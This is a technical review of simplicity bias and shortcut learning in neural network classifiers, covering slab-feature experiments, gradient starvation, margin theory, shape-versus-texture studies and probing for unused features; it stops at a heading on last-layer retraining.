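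On MNIST, this method shortened the delay between fitting the training examples and doing well on new ones, but it reached lower final test accuracy than ordinary optimizers did. Switching to an ordinary optimizer partway through training restored the accuracy. The researchers suspect that curvature-based methods keep the network close to the lazy regime, where its hidden units barely change. If so, the lower accuracy comes from less feature learning and doesn't show that learning low frequencies first is useful in itself.

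### Training to very small loss

The length of training can also affect the bias. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, analyse two-layer networks with small initial weights and a slightly smoothed ReLU. Early in training, some hidden units line up with a few data-dependent directions, and the rest stay too small to matter. The number of directions does not depend on the number of units.

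Tsoy and Konstantinov then follow one kind of data to the end of training. The positive examples lie near (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the negative ones near (0, 1) and (0, −1), so no straight line separates the classes. The units that matter line up with these four directions. As the loss approaches zero, the network's weights grow, and everything except the four directions becomes negligible by comparison. The bias therefore strengthens after the network classifies every example correctly. This last step of the proof assumes that a network with only four units converges in the same way, which they support with simulations.

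One experiment trained a ResNet-18 on images that joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photo. In training, the digit always matched the photo's class, so the network could ignore the photo. The researchers periodically froze the network and fitted a linear classifier to its last-layer features, using new images in which digits and photos were unrelated. This classifier identified the photo's class at most about 45% of the time, compared with about 90% for a network trained on the photos alone.

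With a light penalty on large coefficients, the linear classifier's accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points between passes 64 and 256 through the training data. Without the penalty, accuracy did not fall, but the coefficients became much larger. Longer training had weakened the information about the photos in the network's features without erasing it.

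## Do networks ignore complex features when a simple one will do?

Networks often ignore complex features when a simple one is enough, at least on datasets built to test this. The effect is weaker on natural images, where networks rely on some features more than others but usually lose accuracy when researchers remove any one of them.

### Linear and slab features

Shah and colleagues built their data from features whose complexity they could measure by counting the cuts needed to separate the two classes. A linear feature needs one cut, at zero, because its values lie between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones. In a slab feature, the classes alternate along the number line. A 5-slab feature has five separate stretches and needs four cuts, and a 7-slab feature needs six. Each feature predicts the label perfectly by itself.

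The main data set had 50 features, one linear and 49 with five slabs. The researchers rotated the data at random before training, so no single input number corresponded to a feature. In another data set, the simplest feature had five slabs and the other 49 had seven, so even the simplest rule was nonlinear. They also stacked pairs of images, so that every image in one class showed a handwritten zero above an automobile and every image in the other showed a handwritten one above a truck.

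To test whether a trained network used a feature, they shuffled that feature's values across the examples and computed the AUC, which is 1.0 when the network's outputs separate the two classes perfectly and about 0.5 when the outputs carry no information about the label.

Scrambling the simplest feature lowered the AUC to about 0.5 in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, while scrambling all the other features at once left it at 1.0. The size of the outputs also hardly changed, so the networks were about as confident when the other 49 features contradicted the simple one as when all 50 agreed. The result was the same for a network with 2,000 hidden units on data with one linear feature and 249 slab features.

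The same networks could learn the slab features, reaching 100% accuracy from the same number of examples when the researchers removed the linear feature. On the joined images, four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, told automobiles from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photos alone. The researchers also tried four activation functions, three optimizers, weight decay, dropout (which switches off random units during training) and initial weights ten times larger or smaller, and none of these made a difference.

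Only one change to the training had a clear effect. The researchers first trained a network on slab features alone, then continued training on data in which a linear feature had replaced one of the slabs. This network still relied partly on the slabs but also began to use the linear feature. When they started from weights halfway between this network and a random one, or closer to the random one, the trained network used only the linear feature.

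### When the simple feature is less reliable

A network that ignores redundant features loses no accuracy as long as the data stay the same. Shah and colleagues therefore made the simple, linear feature less predictive than the others by giving it a random value between −0.1 and 0.1, unrelated to the label, in 10% of the examples. The best rule based on this feature alone is right for the other 90% and for half of the noisy examples, so its accuracy is 95%. Each of the 49 other features, which had seven slabs, still predicted the label perfectly.

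Shah and colleagues trained networks of six sizes, trying 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay for each. The best networks reached 94.0% to 94.9% accuracy on new examples, and scrambling the linear feature reduced this to about 50%. Without the linear feature, networks of the same sizes learned the slabs and reached about 100%. Adding a simple but less reliable feature therefore lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, even with no distribution shift. They note that their search doesn't rule out that some version of SGD could avoid this.

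Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, which is more than the linear feature can explain, so the networks must have memorized most of the noisy examples. About 4,000 of the 40,000 training examples were noisy, and their labels were in random order along the linear feature. Separating them by that feature alone would take about 2,000 cuts, but a network with one hidden layer of 300 ReLU units can make only about 300. It must therefore have used the other features to fit these examples, but the fit didn't carry over to new ones. Any single slab feature would have classified all the noisy examples correctly, in both training and testing. Extreme simplicity bias therefore describes the rule a network applies to new examples, and other features can still influence training.

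### Adversarial examples, ensembles and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it. Shah and colleagues argue that relying on one feature makes such changes easier to find. In their data, some inputs lie 0.1 from the cut on the linear feature, so a change of length 0.1 can flip the prediction. If the network took a majority vote of all 50 features, an attacker would have to push about 25 of them across a cut. Moving each of those by 0.1 takes a change of length 0.1·√25 = 0.5.

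They tested this with universal perturbations, single changes that cause errors on most inputs when added. Between 99.3% and 99.9% of the size of these perturbations fell on the simplest feature. On the joined images, the perturbation changed a few pixels of the digit and left the photo unchanged. Different kinds of networks also had almost the same perturbation, because they had learned the same feature. This could explain why perturbations made for one network often work on another. But these results come from constructed data, so they don't establish that ordinary image networks are vulnerable for the same reason.

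Averaging several networks, a common way to improve accuracy, didn't help when one feature was simpler than the rest. In this test, the linear feature was uninformative in half the examples, so a rule based on it could be at most 75% accurate. Single networks reached 75%, and ensembles of three, five and ten did no better because all the networks made the same mistakes. Ensembles did help on data with only 5-slab features, where networks with different initial weights relied on different features. Averaging ten of them raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

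Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered as harmfully as possible within a set limit, helped only partly. Shah and colleagues used data with ten 5-slab features whose slabs were close together and ten 7-slab features whose slabs were further apart. A network could resist changes up to a length of 0.62 by using all 20 features, but only up to 0.30 by using the 5-slab features alone. The trained networks used only the 5-slab features and resisted changes up to 0.25. When the training limit was 0.30 or more, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%.

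On the joined images, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from about zero to at least 98%, but Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the photos. The column in their table for accuracy with scrambled photos probably shows the effect of scrambling the digits instead. It gives an accuracy near 50%, which would mean that the networks relied on the photos. But it gives the same figure for ordinary networks, which kept an AUC of 1.0 with scrambled photos in the other experiments.

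### A theorem and an objection

Shah and colleagues also proved that the bias occurs in one simple case. Each example has a linear feature, which is 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, and a 3-slab feature, which is 0 for negative examples and either 1 or −1 for positive ones. The remaining inputs are noise. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and small initial weights, trained on large batches, reaches a very small test error after a fixed number of steps. By then, its weights on the linear feature are larger than its weights on the slab feature by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of the number of inputs. The slab weights have barely changed. The theorem doesn't cover much longer training.

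Reviewers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, disagreed about how much the paper by Shah and colleagues showed. One argued that researchers can always construct data on which a learner with a given preference fails, so the practical importance of the result depends on whether real data resemble the constructed data. The same reviewer asked why digits should count as simpler than photos, which is intuitive but not justified in the paper. Another thought Shah and colleagues used the word "explains" too freely, because they had tested their account of adversarial examples and distribution shift only on toy data.

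### Dependence on a few directions

A test on real data needs a definition of simplicity that doesn't rely on hand-designed features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proposed one in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. By their definition, a network has simplicity bias if its output depends on only a few directions in the high-dimensional space of inputs, and a new network can still classify well without those directions.

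To check the first condition, they build a mixed input that has the values of example A along the chosen directions and the values of example B along all the others. If the network's output for the mixed input is about the same as for A, the output depends only on the chosen directions.

Very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer provably favor simple features on a broader class of data than Shah and colleagues covered. The proof assumes that exactly one feature separates the classes with a single threshold, and that the features are independent of one another among examples with the same label. If training converges from small enough initial weights, the trained network uses only that feature, however many others could also classify the data. A separate theorem covers the lazy regime, in which the hidden units barely change, but only for one data set.

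The proof relies on a result by Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach (2020) that such networks converge to the solution with the largest margin. Margin here means the smallest output in favour of the correct class that a network produces when the total size of its weights is fixed. Shah and colleagues use the word for the distance from an example to the boundary, so their finding that trained networks have small margins is compatible with the theorem. A linear feature gives large outputs with small weights, because one hidden unit can respond to every positive example. A slab feature needs different units for the positive examples on each side of the negative ones, so each unit's weights help only some examples.

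Morwani and colleagues ran images through a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, which turned each image into 2,048 numbers. They then trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on these numbers. Their datasets included Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, and Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds are pictured on water and most landbirds on land.

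| Data set | Directions | Accuracy | Other directions from another image | These directions from another image | New network without these directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% | 91.4% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% | 71.9% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 89.9% |
| Joined digits and photos | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% | 99.0% |

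In every data set, a few of the 2,048 directions determined almost all the predictions, and a new network did nearly as well without them. Replacing the other directions with those from another image still changed the outputs by 25% to 39% on average, but rarely changed the predicted class.

These results are weaker evidence that networks ignore useful features than Shah and colleagues' experiments are. Any linear classifier for two classes depends on exactly one direction, even if that direction is a weighted sum of colour, shape and other features. The ResNet-50 had also already learned to separate the Imagenette classes, because they come from ImageNet. Its 2,048 numbers probably repeat the same information many times, so a new network could do well without the main direction by using another copy of the same feature.

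Morwani and colleagues used their method to build more varied ensembles. They trained one network, removed the main directions it used, trained a second network on what remained, and averaged the two outputs. On Waterbirds, they measured how little the two networks' errors overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 100%. The score was 2.9% for networks trained independently and 14.5% for networks trained in sequence. The sequential ensembles were also more accurate than the independent ones when they added random noise to the 2,048 input numbers. But Waterbirds was designed to test whether networks misclassify birds on unusual backgrounds, and resistance to random noise doesn't show that the method prevents those errors.

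### When the simple feature settles only part of the label

In the data sets of Shah and colleagues, the simple feature alone could predict every label, or nearly every one. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) tested what networks do when the simple feature only narrows the choice of label. He joined digits to photos from four CIFAR-10 classes and used the photo's class as the label. In training, one digit appeared only with automobiles and cats, and the other only with trucks and dogs. The digit therefore ruled out two of the four labels, and the network needed the photo to choose between the other two.

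Du then tested the network on all combinations of digits and photos. When the digit was a 1, which had appeared with automobiles and cats in training, the network chose one of those two labels 99.7% of the time, whatever the photo showed. It labeled 99% of the dog photos with this digit as cats. Overall it was right 49% of the time, because half the test images had a digit that had never appeared with the correct label in training. A network trained on the photos alone was right 88% of the time.

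The network still used the photos, however. It distinguished vehicles from animals 97% of the time, compared with 98% for the network trained on photos alone. It had learned to use the digit to pick a pair of labels and the photo to choose between them. Each pair contained one vehicle and one animal, so the network never needed the harder distinctions between automobiles and trucks or between cats and dogs.

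When Du based the labels on the digits instead, the network classified 99% of the test images by the digit and largely ignored the photos. So a network uses a complex feature if the simple one leaves some labels undecided, but perhaps only as much as it needs to decide those labels. Du cautions that such a clean hierarchy may be hard to find outside synthetic data. Retraining only the last layer on images without the misleading link recovered part of the lost accuracy (see the next section).

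### Texture and shape in image networks

In natural photographs, features such as shape and texture overlap, so researchers can't scramble one as cleanly as they can swap a digit. In the best-known attempt to separate them, Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) used software that repaints one image in the style of another to produce, for example, a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People mostly classified these pictures by shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified them by texture.

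Researchers usually report the result as a shape-bias score. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) gives the formula as

shape bias = N_shape/(N_shape + N_texture),

where N_shape is the number of images that the model classifies by shape and N_texture the number it classifies by texture. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), a standard ResNet-50 chooses the texture on 70–80% of trials.

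The score leaves out images that the model assigns to neither class, which makes it easy to misread. Suppose a model classifies 150 of 1,000 images by shape and 350 by texture, so its score is 0.30. If it then gets worse at recognizing textures and classifies only 100 images by texture, its score rises to 0.60, though it is no better at recognizing shapes. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports a problem of this kind, in which removing background texture from the test images raised the scores of ordinary networks by as much as training on repainted images did.

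Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make a similar criticism. In the 2019 images, the texture covers the background as well as the object, and it often contains colours and pieces of outline. Participants in the 2019 study also chose their answers by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to look for shapes.

Their own test removes one feature at a time and measures the remaining accuracy. They shuffled the tiles of a 3×3 grid to disturb an object's overall shape, shuffled the tiles of a 6×6 grid to disturb its local shape, smoothed the image to reduce texture, and removed the colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 images into 16 categories. The table shows accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered images.

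| | Overall shape disturbed | Local shape disturbed | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT, a Transformer for images | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

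Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in preference for texture. The older ResNet-50 was far more sensitive than people to local shape, but modern training removed much of the difference without changing the architecture. The network trained on captioned images came closest to people.

The comparison between shape and texture is less reliable, because the alterations differ in strength. The researchers measured that smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling the 6×6 grid left about 18% of the shape. The ResNet-50 might have lost more accuracy if the smoothing had removed more texture. The researchers also chose most of the images because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence. Comparisons between people and networks on the same altered images don't depend on the two alterations being equally strong.

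*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also finds less reliance on texture than the 2019 method did. Its benchmark gives an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 a texture score of 0.49, compared with 0.77 when it uses the older images. The older finding still describes what standard networks do when shape and texture conflict, but it is poor evidence that they need texture to recognize ordinary photos.

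None of these networks relied on a single feature, even though some features in photographs are much simpler than others. A photo's average colour, for example, is a weighted sum of its pixels. But when Burgert and colleagues left only the colour intact, the networks lost nearly all their accuracy. Colour alone doesn't predict the class of an ordinary photo well enough to replace shape, so networks have to learn both, much as Du's network had to use the photos.

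ResNet-50s relied on different features when trained from scratch on other kinds of images. Those trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. This makes sense, since colour matters in diagnosing many tissue samples, and fields or housing areas look like textures from above.

Relying on a simple feature becomes a problem when that feature predicts the label well for the wrong reason. The Gradient's article on shortcuts describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the network could guess reasonably well with little information about the lungs.

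### Easy and hard groups

A preference for simple rules could also favour some examples over others, even when no feature is misleading. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, studied data with two equal-sized groups, one easier to classify than the other. They trained a network on each group separately and then on both together, and divided the accuracy gap between the groups after joint training by the gap after separate training. If the network scores 95% and 85% on the groups when trained separately, and 94% and 82% when trained on both, the gap grows from 10 to 12 points and the ratio is 1.2. They call a ratio above 1 difficulty amplification.

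One experiment used two groups of photos from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. In the easy group, the network had to tell flowers from aquatic mammals, and in the hard group, medium-sized mammals from carnivores. A ResNet-18 trained on both groups eventually classified all the training examples correctly, but it learned the easy group faster and did worse on new hard examples than a network trained only on the hard group.

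Across 30 such pairs of groups, the ratio was about 1.19 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 for LeNet, a much smaller and older network. Bell and Sagun suggest that the simplest networks may have shown no amplification because they did badly on every group. The ratio for ResNet-18 peaked at about 1.2 early in training, then fell to a little over 1, so stopping training early made the imbalance worse. Widening the network brought the ratio close to 1.

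Which groups are hard depends on the network as well as the data. The distance between two classes' average images explained only about 6% of the variation in how well a ResNet-18 could tell them apart, so checking a data set before training can't reliably identify the groups a network will do badly on.

Bell and Sagun found similar effects in photographs of people and households. They trained a ResNet-18 to estimate age from faces in FairFace, a data set labelled by perceived race, after giving each racial group the same number of images and the same distribution of ages. The network was least accurate on faces labelled Black, and all but one of the gaps between this group and the others were larger than when networks were trained on each group separately. Gaps relative to faces labelled white were smaller than with separate training. In Dollar Street, a collection of household photos from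 around the world, the gaps between the poorest quarter of households and the others also grew. Adding more images of faces labelled Black narrowed the gaps on FairFace, and showing the network the existing ones more often narrowed them by a smaller amount.

Simplicity bias is a plausible explanation for this amplification, but one experiment doesn't fit it well. Bell and Sagun added a penalty that pushed the slope of the network's output towards a chosen value. A low value favours simpler functions, so if simplicity bias caused the amplification, a low value should have increased it. Instead, the ratio fell below 1 for every value they tried.

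## What decides which feature wins, and can the losing one be recovered?

When several features predict the label, a network usually relies most on the one it can extract most easily, even if another is more reliable. Cross-entropy loss strengthens this preference, because examples that the network already classifies confidently have little effect on its weights. The network often still represents the losing feature, and retraining the last layer can make the network use it. But the training data alone rarely show which feature the network should use, so methods that recover the losing one need outside information or a strong assumption about the data.

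### Gradient starvation

Suppose a classifier's two classes are labelled −1 and 1. In this section, an example's margin m is the network's output multiplied by the correct label. A positive margin means the prediction is correct, and a large positive margin means it is also confident. The cross-entropy loss on the example is log(1 + e^(−m)). Its slope with respect to m is −1/(1 + e^m), so the factor 1/(1 + e^m) scales every weight change the example causes.

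At the start of training, m is close to 0 and the factor is 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised m to 4, the factor is 0.018, about 28 times smaller. The example then hardly affects the weights, including those that could have learned its other features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for this effect, in an analysis where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

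A linear classifier with two inputs shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose both inputs always have the same sign as the label, but one has size 3 and the other size 1. Under gradient descent, their contributions to the margin m grow at rates 9/(1 + e^m) and 1/(1 + e^m), so the small input always supplies a tenth of the margin. The table compares its contribution with what it would be if the large input were missing.

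| Training time | Small input's contribution, large input present | Small input's contribution, large input missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 4.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 6.90 |

The small input predicts the label equally well with or without the large input. The classifier learns less from it when the large input is present because fitting the large input has already made the loss small.

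In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) define one feature as starving another if making the first stronger lowers the network's response to the second at the end of training. They prove that this happens with two classes and two features of unequal strength that overlap slightly across the training examples, if the network is wide enough for its neural tangent kernel to stay constant. With squared loss, such a network reduces each part of its error at its own rate, regardless of the others. Cross-entropy links the parts, because its gradient contains the factor 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the example's margin, which depends on everything the network has learned about that example.

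They also showed the effect on points in a plane, using a ReLU network with 500 hidden units. When no straight line separated the two classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes with a narrow gap. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Training longer, adding weight decay or dropout, and switching to Adam did not bring back the curved boundary.

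### A penalty on the outputs

Pezeshki and colleagues propose a remedy called spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty of (λ/2)·ŷ² on each output ŷ, taken before it is converted into a probability. The network can then no longer lower its loss by making its outputs ever larger. The loss on each example is lowest at the margin m that satisfies 1/(1 + e^m) = λm, which is about 1.6 for λ = 0.1. In the equations for very wide networks, the penalty removes the terms through which the strength of one feature affects how another is learned.

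One test of the penalty used Colored MNIST, where a network must tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The colour of the digit agrees with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that recognised every digit correctly would score only 75%. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images and training with the penalty reached 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey images.

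The penalized network had also learned the colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the colour, both networks followed the colour and scored 9.4%. But the ordinary network was completely confident in these predictions and the penalized one was not, so in the penalized network the shape of a digit could outweigh its colour.

The penalty also helped on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos in which the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair. Only 0.85% of the training images show blond men, so a network can use gender as a shortcut. To measure how much it does, researchers group the images by hair colour and gender and report the accuracy on the group where the network does worst. The penalty raised this worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%.

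These gains depended on careful tuning. For Colored MNIST, Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings using the test images, as earlier work on this benchmark had done, and they warn that this isn't possible in general. For CelebA, they used a version of the penalty with four adjustable settings.

### Memorizing the exceptions

Starvation affects the examples that the easy feature classifies correctly. The examples it misclassifies keep a low margin and a large gradient, but this doesn't necessarily force the network to learn the robust feature. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a classifier can fit these examples without that feature.

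In one experiment, a linear classifier with 300 inputs was trained on 1,000 examples. One input always equalled the label. Another, the shortcut, was ten times as large and agreed with the label in 90% of the examples. The other 298 were random noise. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on the training examples. On new examples in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

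When a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every example a margin of at least 1. Suppose the inputs are a robust feature, a shortcut that fails on ten examples, and 1,000 noise inputs. A weight of 1 on the robust feature gives every example a margin of 1, with a squared weight of 1. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives the ordinary examples the same margin with a squared weight of only 0.01, but it gives the ten exceptions a margin of −1.

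The classifier can correct the exceptions using the 1,000 noise inputs, because each exception has its own random pattern across them. Raising the exceptions' margins from −1 to 1 takes noise weights whose squares add up to about 4 × 10/1,000 = 0.04, if we ignore their small effect on the other examples. The squared weights then total 0.05 instead of 1. The classifier therefore relies on the shortcut plus ten memorized corrections, which don't help on new examples. Similarly, when the simple feature was unreliable, the networks of Shah and colleagues fit nearly all the noisy training examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

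Puli and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the exceptions are few compared with the noise inputs and the shortcut is large enough. The classifier doesn't need to have more weights than training examples, a condition others had suggested as a cause of shortcut learning.

One proposed remedy is to use loss functions that start to rise again once a margin passes a threshold, so that training moves all margins towards the same value. A classifier that relies on the shortcut has larger margins where the shortcut is right than where it is wrong, so these losses discourage relying on it. In the linear task, if there are fewer input features than examples, the only classifier with equal margins on all training examples uses the robust feature alone.

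Spectral decoupling also moves margins towards a common value, and Puli and colleagues think this explains its success better than the starvation theory does. It works in their linear task even though that task violates an assumption of the theory. They compared it with ordinary training and with Just Train Twice, which trains one network, then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. The table gives worst-group accuracy on CelebA, the Waterbirds photos and CivilComments. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic online comments, and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions a demographic group. In the columns marked "known", they used group labels on validation data to choose the training settings.

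| Method | CelebA, known | CelebA, unknown | Waterbirds, known | Waterbirds, unknown | CivilComments, known | CivilComments, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8% | 57.5% | 70.8% | 69.1% | 60.1% | 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% | 53.3% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 69.9% | 53.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% | 70.3% | 80.5% | 78.7% | 69.9% | 67.8% |

Each figure averages only two runs, but spectral decoupling beat ordinary training in every column. With group labels, its advantage on CelebA was about 9 percentage points, compared with 43 in *Gradient Starvation*. Tuning probably accounts for much of the difference, because changing only the learning rate and weight decay moved the ordinary network's worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues suggest that a large learning rate combined with large weight decay makes training unstable enough to stop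 margins from growing.

The margin-based explanation describes where training would end if it continued long enough. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the features of image and text networks and found that the classifiers approached the largest-margin solution extremely slowly. The smallest margin was also a poor guide to accuracy on different groups. The theorem may therefore explain less about networks trained for an ordinary length of time than about a linear classifier trained for 50,000 passes over the data.

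### Predictivity and availability

In the linear task, the shortcut won because it was larger, even though it was less reliable. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) studied this trade-off by varying a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) separately from its availability (how easily a network can extract it).

Each example was generated from two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the core feature. The sign of the core number matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut number matched it at most that often. The researchers multiplied each number by an amplification factor, spread it over 100 inputs along a random direction, and added the two results. Raising the shortcut's amplification made the shortcut more available without making it more predictive.

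The best possible classifier also uses the shortcut to some extent, because the two features together carry more information than either alone. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that of the best classifier. They calculated reliance from the network's decisions on a grid of 900 combinations of the two numbers. A bias of 0 means the network relies on the shortcut as much as the best classifier does, and the maximum is 1.

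When both features were 90% predictive, networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even though it was less predictive. With a shortcut that was 85% predictive and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, the bias increased with the number of layers. Linear networks were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias.

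This seems to conflict with the result of Puli and colleagues, whose linear classifier relied heavily on a shortcut. The difference is probably due to the noise inputs in their data, which the classifier could use to memorize exceptions. In the data of Hermann and colleagues, every input is a mixture of the same two numbers, so a linear classifier can't memorize exceptions. It has to weigh the two features against each other, and it can cancel any amplification of a feature by using a smaller weight.

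Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer, using an approximation to the neural tangent kernel. With a linear hidden layer, the network's sensitivity to a feature doesn't depend on the feature's availability. With ReLU units, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger a·μ, where a is the amplification and μ is the average distance of the hidden number from zero, which rises with predictivity. If the core feature is right 90% of the time, the formula predicts that the network will prefer a shortcut that is right 85% of the time once it is about 1.24 times as available, or one that is right 60% of the time once it is about 5 times as available. The formula predicts which feature the network prefers but not how strongly, and the approximation assumes that the examples in each class lie close together.

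*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar trade-off for the start of training. A network learns a shortcut of strength β_s before a core feature of strength β_c if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c. If α is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label, the shortcut has to be more than 1.11 times as strong as the core feature to be learned first at 95% agreement, and more than twice as strong at 75%.

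In images, a feature's availability depends partly on how much area it covers. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label, and a ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. In photos from Waterbirds, they kept the bird 99% predictive and made the background increasingly predictive. Accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much faster than it would have for the best possible classifier. It recovered somewhat when they enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background or removed its colour. Networks may rely on backgrounds partly because a background usually fills more of a photo than the object does.

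Availability and predictivity are harder to separate when researchers have to measure availability in a trained network. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rises with its correlation with the label, so the measure partly reflects predictivity. If an image contains several shortcuts, the measure can also miss one that the network learns later than the others.

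How easily a feature can be recovered from an untrained network gives some indication of whether it will win. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images of shapes that varied in colour and texture, passed them through untrained networks, and trained a linear classifier to recover each property from the upper layers. Colour was easiest to recover, then shape, then texture. When two properties predicted the label equally well during training, the networks preferred colour to shape and shape to texture. This order held for both AlexNet and ResNet-50.

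They also tested an easy but less reliable feature on strings of 32 bits. The easy feature was a weighted sum of the first 16 bits, while the hard one required a parity calculation on the other 16 and agreed with the label 90% of the time. The network preferred the easy feature even when it agreed with the label only 80% of the time. Again, the preferred feature was easier to recover from the untrained network.

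### Absent or unused

A feature that has no effect on the predictions may still be present in the network's internal layers. Researchers test this by freezing the network and training a linear classifier to predict the feature from one layer's activations. Hermann and Lampinen got different results for images and bit strings.

Linear classifiers could usually still read the losing property from the image networks better than chance. In some cases, though, it was harder to read than before training, so the networks had partly suppressed a property that predicted every label. In the bit-string network, linear classifiers could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear classifiers did little better. The network still carried some information about individual bits from that half of the string, but had not combined them into the feature.

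Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked the same question about Waterbirds. The standard training set has 4,555 birds against their expected background and 240 against the other one. They made versions with different proportions, trained a ResNet-50 on each, and tested each model on ordinary images and on birds cut out and placed on plain grey.

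| Training images | Worst group, ordinary backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% with the expected background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% with the expected background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% with the expected background | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without any birds on unexpected backgrounds did very badly on such images, but it recognized birds on grey about as well as the others did. It had learned features for birds, but the background outweighed them. A low score on unusual backgrounds doesn't always mean that a network learned the shortcut, since the network in the last row was trained on grey images and had no backgrounds to learn from.

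All these networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, so they probably had useful features for birds before they saw Waterbirds. To check whether the result depends on this pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 from scratch on joined images like those of Shah and colleagues. The upper half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the lower half showed another pair of digits, two kinds of clothing, or automobiles and trucks. When the upper half agreed with the label in every training image, accuracy was 0% on the worst group, where the halves disagreed. A linear classifier could still classify the lower half accurately from the last layer when it showed digits or clothing, but not when it showed automobiles and trucks.

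When the upper half agreed with the label in 99% or 95% of the training images, the linear classifier could classify every kind of lower half almost as well as a network trained on the lower half alone. So a few exceptions were enough for these networks to represent the complex feature, even when they didn't rely on it.

These results are compatible with extreme simplicity bias, because Shah and colleagues tested whether scrambling the complex features changed the predictions. If the last layer gives a feature almost no weight, the predictions stay the same however well the earlier layers represent it. But reading a feature from a layer doesn't prove that training put it there, since Hermann and Lampinen could read several features from untrained networks. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a control for this and concluded that the networks had learned about the lower half of the images during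 training.

### Retraining the last layer

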